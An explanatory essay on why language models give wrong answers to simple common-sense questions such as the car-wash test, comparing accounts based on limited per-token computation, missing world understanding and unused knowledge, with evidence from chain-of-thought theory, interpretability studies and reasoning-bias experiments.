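# Why Language Models Fail at Common Sense: No Time to Think, or No Understanding?

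## Two explanations for the same mistake

The car-wash question is a one-line test of common sense for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A user writes, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away ..." The user should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash to be washed there, but many models recommend walking. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the question's spread to a Mastodon post on 15 February 2026, in which all four chat assistants answered incorrectly. Later that month, Wunderlich asked 53 models the question ten times each, and only five chose driving every time (*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, 2026).

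The wrong answers give similar reasons for walking: fifty metres is a short distance, walking saves fuel, and it is better for the environment. These reasons are all true, and Wunderlich calls this "correct reasoning about the wrong problem". They would justify walking if the user wanted to buy a gift card at the car wash, a variant that Li and colleagues use, since a person can carry a gift card home. But the answer to the original question depends on a fact the user never mentions, that the car has to make the trip too. Li and colleagues call an unstated fact like this a hidden constraint. The short distance is a salient cue, a prominent detail that suggests an answer.

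People disagree about why the model makes this mistake. Defenders of GPT-4 argued in 2023 that the model has to give its first impression and has no room to reflect. The other explanation is that it doesn't really understand cars, places and errands, and that its fluency hides this until someone asks a question like this one. More reasoning should fix the mistake if the problem is haste, but not if the model lacks understanding.

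"Common sense" here means knowledge of the everyday world that people leave unsaid because they expect everyone to have it. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built more than a thousand test questions on such facts. The facts concern physical objects (a slotted spoon will not carry water), time (buying umbrellas today cannot prevent yesterday's rain), and rules and institutions (you cannot pay with a photograph of banknotes). *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey of the field by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), also covers social knowledge, such as the fact that another person may believe something false.

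### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and its basic operation is to predict the next token. In an example from Steve Newman's essay *Process vs. Product*, a model given "The capital of France is" should put a high probability on "Paris". The network turns the text so far into numbers and sends them through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the previous layer's output. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The software then picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

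The designers fix the number of layers in advance, so each forward pass uses the same number of layers whether the question is hard or easy. An immediate answer is one with no written reasoning before it. If a user demands a one-word reply to the car-wash question, the model may have to choose between "walk" and "drive" in a single forward pass.

A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Each token becomes input to the later passes, so they can use earlier results, much as a person does when working out a long sum on paper. In *GPT-4 Doesn't Figure Things Out, It Already Knows Them*, Newman (2023) asked GPT-4 to add the number of letters in "Afghanistan", the number of zodiac signs and the number of astronauts who have walked on the Moon. The model wrote out its steps and correctly answered 35. When Newman asked for a single number with no working,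 it answered 55, then 43 and 63 on further tries.

In the sample replies to the car-wash question that Wu and colleagues print, the chatbots first recommend walking and then list their reasons. Reasons that come after a recommendation cannot have influenced it, so even a long reply that seems thoughtful can contain an immediate answer.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could write a chain of thought, and it did so for Newman's sum without being asked. But whether it wrote one, and how long it went on, depended on the prompt and on patterns from its general training. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 get further training. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe the usual method, in which developers train the model on selected examples of step-by-step reasoning, then use reinforcement learning to reward correct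 answers to problems that a program can check. The model then writes long reasoning before it answers, and its operators can adjust how many tokens it uses for this. The checkable problems come from formal subjects such as mathematics, so the training does not directly target questions about errands and car washes. Still, if a lack of room to reflect caused the common-sense errors, reasoning models should make far fewer of them.

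### Fast and slow thinking

Much of the dispute relies on a comparison with human psychology. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Daniel Kahneman popularised a division of thought into System 1, which is fast, automatic and effortless, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. A model's immediate answer resembles System 1, while a chain of thought resembles System 2. Antikythera's *Generality*, a chapter of an online book about intelligence, draws this parallel and gives some evidence for it. Researchers gave chatbots tests that psychologists use to expose System 1 biases. Without a chain of thought, the chatbots tended to take the same kinds of shortcuts as people, but with one they avoided many of the errors.

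This analogy is loose. The same network produces both the quick answer and the long one, so a chain of thought does not add a second, more logical faculty. (Antikythera takes this as a hint that people, too, may have a single system that can run in one step or in many.) A bigger difficulty is that most people don't need System 2 for the car-wash question, because they picture the errand with the car in it. Their first impressions are sometimes wrong. In a poll of 10,000 people that Wunderlich reports, 28.5 per cent chose walking. Anyone who blames the model's errors on haste still has to explain why its hasty answer is so often worse than a person's.

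### Three accounts of the error

On the forced-answer account, the error is a first impression that reflection would correct. The model does a fixed amount of computation in each forward pass and cannot take back a token it has written. This explains the failed sum well, because the sum needs several intermediate results. It explains the car wash mistake less well, because only one step separates the question from the answer. A defender of the account has to add that the model can miss even a single step if the wording doesn't prompt it.

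The missing-understanding account attributes the mistake to what the model has learned. A person who imagines the walk can see that they would arrive without the car. They use a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change, in which the car stays where it is until somebody moves it. On this account, the language model has learned only that text about short distances tends to include advice to walk. Proponents point to how models learn. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, observes that a child learns the basics of the physical and social worlds by interacting with them. Song and colleagues report the related argument that language models learn passively from text, with no experience to correct them. If that is right, such training should be worst at teaching the facts people find too obvious to write down.

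A third possibility, the unused-knowledge account, is that the model has the relevant fact but a stronger cue keeps the model from using it. People do something similar when they mean to stop at a shop on the way home but drive past it. One reply in Wunderlich's test fits this account closely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash anyway, and then chose walking.

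The forced-answer and unused-knowledge accounts overlap, since a strong cue may determine the answer precisely because the model answers at once. But they imply different remedies. If the only problem is that the model answers too quickly, almost any reflection should help. If the model overlooks the car because it focuses on the distance, reflection helps only when it addresses what the errand requires, and a long chain of thought about fuel and exercise could make matters worse. Four changes to the test help distinguish the two accounts.

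| Change to the test | Forced-answer account | Missing-understanding account | Unused-knowledge account |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The model reasons first | Most errors disappear | Little improves; the reasoning defends walking | Errors disappear if the reasoning reaches the car, and persist if it stays on the distance |
| (b) The user asks for the missing fact directly | Right, because one pass is enough for one fact | Wrong, or right only in familiar cases | Right, even just after the model has said "walk" |
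| (c) The constraint no longer applies (the user wants a gift card) | "Walk"; with reasoning, the model tells the two errands apart | The same answer to both errands, even with reasoning | "Walk", with a stronger preference than when the car needs washing |
| (d) The user rewords the question | Immediate answers stay unreliable; reasoning repairs them in any wording | Success depends on resemblance to familiar text | Success rises as the distance becomes less prominent |

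None of these tests is decisive alone. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5's correct answers to the car-wash question rose from 0 to 17 out of 20 when it was told to set out the situation and the task before answering. The instruction gave the model more text to work with and also directed that text at the goal, so the result fits both the forced-answer and unused-knowledge accounts.

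Asking for the fact directly has a different weakness, because a question like "Does the car have to be at the car wash?" nearly gives the answer away. Even if the model answers correctly, a supporter of the missing-understanding account can argue that it doesn't understand the fact if it can't use it when it matters. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what should count as understanding, which no test score can settle.

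The gift-card version helps test why a model recommends driving to the car wash. The model may have registered that the car must be there, or it may simply favour driving whenever that is an option. Li and colleagues separate the two explanations with a measure they call selectivity, which is the probability that the model picks the demanding option (here, driving) when the constraint applies, minus the probability that it picks that option when the constraint does not apply. A model that always picks driving gets full marks on the original question but has a selectivity of zero.

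### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished between competence, the knowledge or capacity that underlies an ability, and performance, what someone does with it on a particular occasion. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020) gives this example in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* and argues that researchers should apply the same distinction to machines. Millière and Rathkopf define the two terms without presuming that a machine knows anything. In their definition, performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, as when a student who lacks competence passes a test by cheating or a competent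 student panics and fails.

A single failure does not show that an ability is absent. Babies drop their toys as if they did not expect them to fall, but Firestone describes experiments in which infants stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. They have the expectation but lack the motor control to act on it. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a failure counts against an ability only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with having the ability. Language models' trouble with the spelling of "strawberry" is an example. A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to its letters, so the mistake is more like a failure to see the letters than a failure to reason about them.

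A correct answer is better evidence, since a system that lacks an ability altogether should succeed only by luck or by some other route. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that one success does not establish a capacity either. In Wunderlich's first round, the model Sonar correctly chose driving, arguing that walking burns calories, that producing food causes pollution, and that a short drive is therefore cleaner. In ten further runs, it gave the same argument but concluded each time that the user should walk.

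The forced-answer and unused-knowledge accounts both explain the car-wash error as a failure of performance, and the obstacles they propose resemble those in Millière and Rathkopf's paper. One is a limit on how much computation a model can do before it answers. Another is interference, where one process inside a network disrupts another. In experiments on small networks that learned a form of arithmetic, even after a network had developed a general method, answers it had memorised earlier kept disrupting its results until further training removed them.

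The missing-understanding account is a claim about competence, and it needs stronger evidence. Firestone's example is the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky. Chimpanzees cannot produce English speech sounds, so their silence proves little about their capacity for language. Researchers therefore had a human family raise Nim and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because signing removed the vocal obstacle, his failure was evidence that he lacked the ability itself. For a language model, the equivalent is an error that persists after the experimenter has allowed ample reasoning and taken the misleading distance out of the question. Evidence for the other two accounts has to be more like the infant studies. The model must succeed once the experimenter removes the obstacle without telling it about the car.

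## The argument that GPT-4 could only give first impressions

GPT-4 was good at some hard things and bad at some easy ones. It passed the Advanced Placement exam in calculus, which American school pupils take for university credit. Yet when Newman asked it for three numbers that would form a prime when written side by side, it picked 2, 3 and 7 and announced that 237 is prime. (It is 3 times 79.)

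In 2023, several people traced this unevenness to how GPT-4 produces text. They argued that it does a fixed amount of computation for each token, cannot revise what it has already written, and learned from texts that show finished thoughts without the thinking behind them. If all three claims are true, a wrong answer may be only a first impression, and a poor guide to what the model could work out with more room to reason.

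### The three premises

In *State of GPT* (2023), a talk at a Microsoft developer conference, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described the work a person does to write "California's population is 53 times that of Alaska." The writer looks up the two populations (39.2 million and 0.74 million), uses a calculator because the division is too hard to do mentally, checks that 53 is plausible, and rewrites a clumsy first draft. A language model producing the same sentence spends about as much computation on "53" as on "that". Karpathy advised spreading the reasoning over more text, because "models need tokens to think".

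Others made the same point. *The Limitations of GPT-4*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that the network has a limited number of processing steps for each token, which puts "a hard cap on sequential thought". In an interview for *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down* (Reese, 2023), the Stanford researcher Michal Kosinski said that such models have no "internal reasoning loops", cannot pause to examine an assumption, and can only "intuit the next word in a sentence".

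The model also can't erase anything. Newman describes it as adding one word at a time to an "immutable transcript". It can write "on second thought" and start again, but the abandoned attempt stays in the text and goes into every later forward pass. Karpathy similarly points out that because the software picks each token partly at random, a model can start on a bad line of thought by bad luck and then be "stuck with it".

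The rest of Newman's conversation about primes shows GPT-4 committing to an answer too early. When Newman asked whether the answer was correct, GPT-4 apologised, gave the factors of 237 as 3 and 79, and offered the digits 2, 3 and 1 instead, but 231 is also divisible by 3. GPT-4 could evidently factorise 237, but it did so only after calling the number prime.

GPT-4 could, however, have tested 237 before it answered by writing "237 is 3 times 79, so try another", but it didn't. The argument explains this with its premise about training text. Most writing, as Newman notes, is the end product of a thought process. The web contains the sentence about California, but rarely the look-ups, calculations and discarded drafts behind it. A model that learns to continue such text learns to state results. So GPT-4 needed to write out its steps because it did so little computation per token, but it often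 failed to write them because its training texts had left them out.

There are exceptions, such as textbooks with worked examples, and GPT-4 did write out its steps for some questions. Newman could not tell whether it did so because of such texts, later training that rewarded correct answers, or a hidden instruction in ChatGPT. Of the three premises, this one depends most on the models of its time, because developers have since trained reasoning models to write the missing steps.

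Newman compares the result to what a person says when they aren't really thinking, and cites the title of a 2019 blog post by Sarah Constantin, "Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences". GPT-4 could in principle plan a whole reply while computing its first word, but that would be like planning an essay in your head in the time it takes to choose one word.

The comparison excuses GPT-4's failures, but not everyone who supplied its premises meant to excuse them. Newman concluded that GPT-4 relied heavily on memorised patterns and was further from human-level intelligence than it seemed. He also reported that it kept failing a river-crossing puzzle however much it wrote. He quotes Microsoft researchers who tested an early version of GPT-4 and blamed next-word prediction for its poor planning and inability to backtrack. In the same passage, they wrote that this process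 works without any "global or deep understanding" of the task. *The Limitations of GPT-4* lists the lack of slow thinking and the lack of a physical or mechanical understanding of the world as separate gaps, and attributes the second to training that involves no interaction with the world.

Someone can therefore accept all three premises and still think that GPT-4 lacked common sense. A defence based on them also has to show that haste caused the particular errors in question. But Reese reports that in Kosinski's research, ChatGPT outperformed people on puzzles designed to provoke hasty mistakes, even when the researchers prevented it from reasoning in writing. Kosinski took this as evidence that the model's intuitions may be better than ours. If so, haste alone doesn't explain the car-wash answers.

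### Newman's sum, step by step

The clearest case for the forced-answer account is Newman's sum about Afghanistan, the zodiac and the Moon. When GPT-4 was free to reply as it liked, it first split the question into three parts. It then wrote that "Afghanistan" has 11 letters, that the zodiac has 12 signs, and that 12 astronauts walked on the Moon. Finally, it copied the three numbers onto one line and added them:

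11 + 12 + 12 = 35

Newman points out that GPT-4 had copied all three numbers next to each other at the end of the text before it had to produce the total. The last forward pass only had to add these three small numbers, which required no knowledge about astronauts.

When Newman allowed only a single number as the answer, the same network had to find three unrelated facts and add them before it could write anything, and it got all three totals wrong. It had no such trouble recalling a single fact, such as the capital of France. Newman concluded that for a language model "the train of thought is an external organ".

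GPT-4 gave all three facts and the correct total when it could write them down, so missing knowledge cannot explain the wrong totals. The forced-answer account seems right here, though the evidence is only a handful of attempts at one question, and counting letters is awkward for a system that reads tokens. The experiment doesn't settle whether a single pass could not have produced 35 or whether GPT-4 just hadn't learned to do it.

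### What a network can compute in one pass

GPT-4 and its rivals are transformers, a type of network in which each layer performs two operations. The first, called attention, gathers information for each position in the text from earlier positions. The second transforms that information. A layer can process all positions at once, but the layers have to run one after another, and their number is fixed. A transformer can therefore do an enormous amount of work in parallel but only a limited number of steps in sequence.

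Theorists describe this limit with circuits, which are diagrams of simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is, and a NOT gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the longest chain of gates between an input and the output, which corresponds to the number of steps that must happen one after another. Four classes of problem matter here:

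- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with the same depth for every input length. The number of gates may grow with the length n, but only polynomially, which means like n² or n³ and not like 2ⁿ. Such circuits cannot tell whether a long string of digits contains an odd or an even number of 1s.
- TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. This makes it possible to count, and to add and multiply whole numbers.
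- NC¹ allows the depth to grow, but only with the logarithm of the input length, so that doubling the length adds a fixed number of steps.
- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Technicalities aside, each class includes the one before it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from the earlier finding that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, tighten the limit to AC⁰ for networks that store each number with a fixed number of digits and round after every operation, as real hardware does. Under those assumptions, a transformer that answers immediately will fail to count once the input is long enough. *The Limitations of GPT-4* considered unreliable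 counting the most telling symptom.

A card-shuffling task shows what lies beyond these limits. Five cards start in the order A B C D E and are rearranged according to a list of instructions. Each instruction lists the cards' old positions in their new order, so 2 3 1 4 5 changes A B C D E to B C A D E.

| Step | Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 2 3 1 4 5 | B C A D E |
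| 2 | 1 2 4 5 3 | B C D E A |
| 3 | 5 2 3 4 1 | A C D E B |

The last card is now B. The order of the instructions matters. If you start with the third and then follow the first and second, the last card is E.

Merging instructions in pairs is faster than going through the list one at a time. You can merge the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at once, and then merge the results the same way. Eight instructions take three rounds, and a thousand take ten. The number of rounds grows slowly but without limit as the list gets longer. The mathematician David Barrington proved in 1986 that a version of this problem is as hard as anything in NC¹. So if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, as most complexity theorists believe, no fixed number of layers is enough for every list.

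However, order doesn't matter when a network adds up a long list of numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by 7. The network can do the counting in parallel, so the problem falls within TC⁰.

School algebra resembles the cards more than the remainders. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied two tasks, working out an arithmetic expression with brackets and solving a set of linear equations. They proved, again assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, that for any number of layers and any width that grows only polynomially, there is a problem size the network can't handle if it has to answer immediately. The tasks are difficult because so much of the work has to wait for other work, even though the total amount of computation is modest.

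### What written steps add

If the model writes down the new row of cards after each instruction, the next forward pass can read that row, apply one more instruction and write the result. Each pass makes at most one small rearrangement, so a list of a thousand instructions needs more tokens but no more layers.

This works because a result that reaches the top of a transformer's layers can return to the bottom as a written token. It has no other way back, since the pass for a later token can use much of what earlier passes computed, but results travel only upwards through the layers. Li, Liu and colleagues describe writing the token as resetting the result's depth to zero. In their proof, the transformer writes one step for each gate in a circuit, so a transformer that writes T steps can imitate any circuit with T gates. Feng and colleagues similarly say that a chain of thought increases the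 network's effective depth in proportion to the chain's length.

No transformer of fixed depth can answer long arithmetic problems immediately, but one with five layers can solve them in writing, by simplifying one operation per line and copying the rest. Four layers are enough for the linear equations. In the experiments, networks that had to answer immediately mostly scored below 60 per cent, while networks that had learned to write out the steps solved the problems reliably, including some longer than those in their training.

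How much a transformer gains depends on how many steps it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal worked this out for an input of n tokens.

| Number of written steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems that need very little memory (the class L); they found no concrete problem for which these few steps help |
| Proportional to n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve in one reading, including the card task (five cards have 120 possible orders) |
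| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

The general result behind the table relates written steps to running time. Write CoT(t) for the problems that a transformer can solve with t written steps, and TIME(t) for those that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps. Then, if we ignore logarithmic factors:

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

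The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The left half holds because the transformer can imitate one step of the machine with each token it writes. The right half holds because an ordinary computer can run the transformer without taking vastly longer. Only the left half needs an idealised form of attention and small changes to the standard design.

These results bear on a dispute in the comments under *The Limitations of GPT-4*. Some readers thought step-by-step prompting would give models the slow thinking they lacked. A reply called any loop that runs through written tokens "fundamentally impoverished", because the model has to squeeze a rich internal state into a few words. The optimists were right in principle, since written tokens are enough for everything in P. But Merrill and Sabharwal think running a large model for a polynomial number of steps would probably be impractical.

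The proofs show that suitable networks exist, but not that training will find them. Li, Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers from scratch on the card task, among others. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20 per cent, the rate expected from guessing one of five numbers. Even shallow networks learned the task when they wrote out the steps.

Li, Liu and colleagues tested whether the written steps helped only because they gave the network more to learn from. They trained other networks to predict the same partial results without receiving them as input. On every task that needs a long sequence of steps, these networks did worse than the ones that received their own partial results as input, and the gap was largest for shallow networks.

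### Why the theorems do not reach the car wash

These theorems are about what happens as problems get longer, so they don't show that a transformer's one-pass answers to common-sense questions are bound to be foolish. Feng and colleagues prove that, for a network of any given depth, some expression is too long, but they don't prove that this expression is short. The car-wash question has eighteen words, and a large enough network could in principle store the answer to every question of that length.

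In the card task, each round of merging doubles the number of instructions the network can handle, so ten rounds cover about a thousand. A network with dozens of layers that had learned this method would fail only on lists far longer than any chain of everyday reasoning. Training may never produce this method, but then the network would fail because of what it has learned, not because its depth is fixed.

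The same point applies to Newman's sum. The three facts don't depend on one another, so a network can look them up in parallel, and adding three numbers is well within TC⁰. Nothing in the theory rules out answering 35 immediately, so GPT-4 failed at something a transformer can do.

In theory, the car-wash question is even easier, since it takes only one or two inferences. To show that the forced-answer account explains the mistake, its defenders need evidence that real models struggle to make even that many inferences in a single pass. Researchers have looked for such evidence by examining what happens inside a model and by measuring how often immediate answers are correct.

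### How much reasoning fits in a single pass

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. One prompt was "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might have done the same, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

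To find out, they built a replacement model that imitates the original but has parts that are easier to interpret. These parts, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts, such as Texas or capital cities. The researchers traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer, and found a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin.

They then tested this path by interfering with the original model. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, it named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. And when they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The last result is the most convincing, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not have produced the capital of California. (Lindsey and colleagues found that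 a direct shortcut also contributed to the original answer.)

The model could also plan ahead. The researchers gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features there and activated one for "green", they changed which word the model was likely to end the line with. The same intervention at other positions had no effect.

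This counts against the claim that a language model can only intuit its next word. The model computed the plan at the line break and used it in later forward passes, although the plan never appeared in the text. The passes are therefore less isolated from one another than the argument from fixed computation per token suggests.

But these are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and found planned rhymes in about half of the poems. Their experiments show that a model can take two steps in a single pass, but not how often it does.

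Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, measured how often language models correctly answer multi-step questions without first writing out their reasoning. A typical question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon, and its reply has to begin with the answer. Longer questions add a third or fourth fact, each of which depends on the one before. Greenblatt chose the questions so that guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5 per cent of the time.

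| Model | Two look-ups in sequence | Three look-ups in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four look-ups, every model was at or near chance. The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts with meaningless extra tokens after the question. Without those tokens, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46 and 18 per cent. Google offers no way to switch off that model's reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround to suppress it. Greenblatt puts the chance that hidden reasoning seriously inflated the scores at a little under 10 per cent.

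For GPT-4, this is good evidence for the forced-answer account. The model was poor at combining facts without writing anything down, so Newman's sum was not a fluke. Results from later models show that missing knowledge need not be the cause of poor immediate answers. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 on immediate answers, but it got 99.7 per cent of the individual look-ups right, and 96.8 per cent of the full questions when it could reason in writing.

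The same measurements are evidence against any fixed limit of one or two steps. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated the question, Opus 4.5 followed chains of two and three links perfectly and chains of four more than 75 per cent of the time, still without written reasoning. The model therefore had enough layers for four steps, but it had trouble recalling several facts from memory one after another.

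Sums are easier, because the model can look up the facts at the same time. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both gave the right answer 128 times out of 128 when asked for the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. On a larger set of two-fact sums, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7 per cent when the prompt repeated the question five times, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 86.7 per cent with no extra tokens. These sums have one fact fewer than Newman's but are the same kind of problem, and models that also answered in a single pass could now usually solve them.

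The way a model has learned its facts matters too. Balesni and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, so that they could not have memorised the combined answer. The models failed to combine two invented facts without written reasoning, yet could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was one they already knew. The depth of the network was the same in both cases. Greenblatt saw a related effect with Opus 4, whose score on two look-ups rose from 31 to 52 per cent when the questions used better-known facts. (Gemini 3 Pro did not improve.)

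All this makes it harder to blame the car-wash mistake on a lack of computation. The question requires no fact as obscure as Tesla's age at death, and the user's message mentions the car, the washing and the place. Greenblatt deliberately excluded facts that a model can get almost directly from the words, such as the name of the 17th US president, because retrieving them hardly counts as a step. The fact that a car wash washes the cars people bring to it is probably more like those facts than like the atomic number of radon.

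The mistakes also look different. GPT-4's wrong totals were 55, 43 and 63, the kind of scatter you would expect from a failed calculation. On the car-wash question, model after model recommends walking and gives the same reasons, which suggests a strong bias towards one answer more than a lack of room to calculate.

This doesn't refute the forced-answer account, because a person in a hurry also falls back on habit. But its defenders can no longer claim that a single pass is too short to reach "drive". They can still say that the model's first impression is based on the distance, and that it would take the car into account if it wrote out what the errand involves before choosing.

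## What changes when a model is told to reason before it answers

The easiest way to test the forced-answer account is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to reason before it answers. Researchers have tried this on many kinds of question since 2022. The instruction helps a lot with arithmetic, but the results are much less consistent with common sense.

### Asking for the steps

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Before each new question, they showed the model eight solved examples that included the reasoning as well as the answer. One test question concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included reasoning, it wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9. On a set of school word problems, the method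 more than doubled the scores of the largest models.

Reasoning before answering did little for easy problems that needed only one step. Scores on those rose very slightly or fell. When the examples gave the answer before the reasoning, the model did about as well as with no reasoning at all. If the reasoning had helped only by activating relevant knowledge, it should have helped in either position.

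*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) then showed that the examples were unnecessary. When the researchers added the words "Let's think step by step", an OpenAI model's score on one set of arithmetic problems rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent. But on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the same words lowered its score from 68.8 to 64.6 per cent. Some of the drop may be due to the scoring. The researchers noticed that the reasoning was often sensible even when the answer was marked wrong, and that the model sometimes didn't narrow its answer to a single option.

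### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

The car-wash question is easy but misleading. That makes it more like puzzles that psychologists designed to provoke hasty mistakes than like long arithmetic problems, which are hard but don't usually mislead anyone. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave such puzzles to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and to 455 people.

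In one classic puzzle, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a whole lake after 48 days. The task is to work out how long it takes to cover half the lake. The answer is 47 days, because a patch that doubles daily covers half the lake the day before it covers all of it. Many people instead halve 48 and say 24, but on day 24 the pads would cover only about one seventeen-millionth of the lake.

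This puzzle belongs to the cognitive reflection test, which has two other types of question. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. People are tempted to say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the other, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and people have to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets, which is also 5 minutes.

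The models had probably seen the originals during training, so the researchers used 50 new versions of each type. They also used 50 semantic illusions, questions that contain a false assumption, such as "Which famous artist designed the famous church, la Sagrada Familia, located in Madrid?" The tempting reply is Antoni Gaudí, but the church is in Barcelona. The researchers marked each reply as correct, as an intuitive error (the answer the puzzle was designed to provoke) or as another error.

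In the table below, GPT-3 means davinci-003, a late and capable version. The human scores on semantic illusions come from *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), an earlier version of the paper.

| Test | Who answered, and how | Correct | Intuitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | People | 38% | 55% |
| | GPT-3, no extra instruction | 5% | 80% |
| | GPT-3, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% |
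| | ChatGPT-3.5, no extra instruction | 59% | 15% |
| | GPT-4, no extra instruction | 95% | 0% |
| | GPT-4, told to give only a short answer | 88% | 10% |
| Semantic illusions | People | 26% | 64% |
| | GPT-3, no extra instruction | 18% | 72% |
| | GPT-3, told to check for invalid assumptions | 54% | 28% |

The smallest models rarely made the intuitive error, because they barely followed the questions. GPT-1 answered one with "a lot". A model that gives the tempting answer to the lily-pond puzzle must at least work out that the question is about half of something. Intuitive errors became common only as the models grew, and the largest GPT-3 models made them on 70 to 90 per cent of the cognitive reflection puzzles.

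GPT-3 never wrote out its reasoning unless asked. When the researchers added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem", it always did, and intuitive errors fell from 80 to 29 per cent. The network and its training were the same, so this is the effect that the forced-answer account predicts. But GPT-3 often avoided the intuitive error and made a different one. Other errors rose from 15 to 43 per cent, and it still did worse than people.

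The researchers also checked whether the model had the knowledge it needed for the semantic illusions. Whenever it gave the tempting answer, they started a new session and asked for the fact directly, for example where the Sagrada Família is. They counted the reply as an intuitive error only if the model knew the fact. GPT-3's 72 per cent therefore includes only cases where it could state the fact but had not used it, as the unused-knowledge account describes. Telling GPT-3 to think carefully and check for invalid assumptions tripled its correct answers, though the instruction also hints that the question contains one.

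The results for the newer models are harder to reconcile with the forced-answer account. ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote out their reasoning for most of the cognitive reflection puzzles without being asked. To prevent this, the researchers told them to give the shortest possible answer with no explanation. The written reasoning disappeared, but ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly and GPT-4's fell only from 95 to 88 per cent. GPT-4's immediate answers were correct more than twice as often as people's, even though people could take time to think.

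So the model's immediate answers had improved. GPT-4 had failed Newman's sum under the same restriction, but that sum required three separate facts. Anyone who knows the trick to the lily-pond puzzle only has to subtract one from a number in the question.

Hagendorff and colleagues showed that even GPT-3 could learn this. They put puzzles of the same type in the prompt, with answers but no reasoning. After seven examples, its accuracy on the doubling puzzles rose from 12 to 92 per cent. GPT-3 needed only two examples to reach 92 per cent on the widget puzzles, but thirty to reach 78 per cent on the bat-and-ball puzzles.

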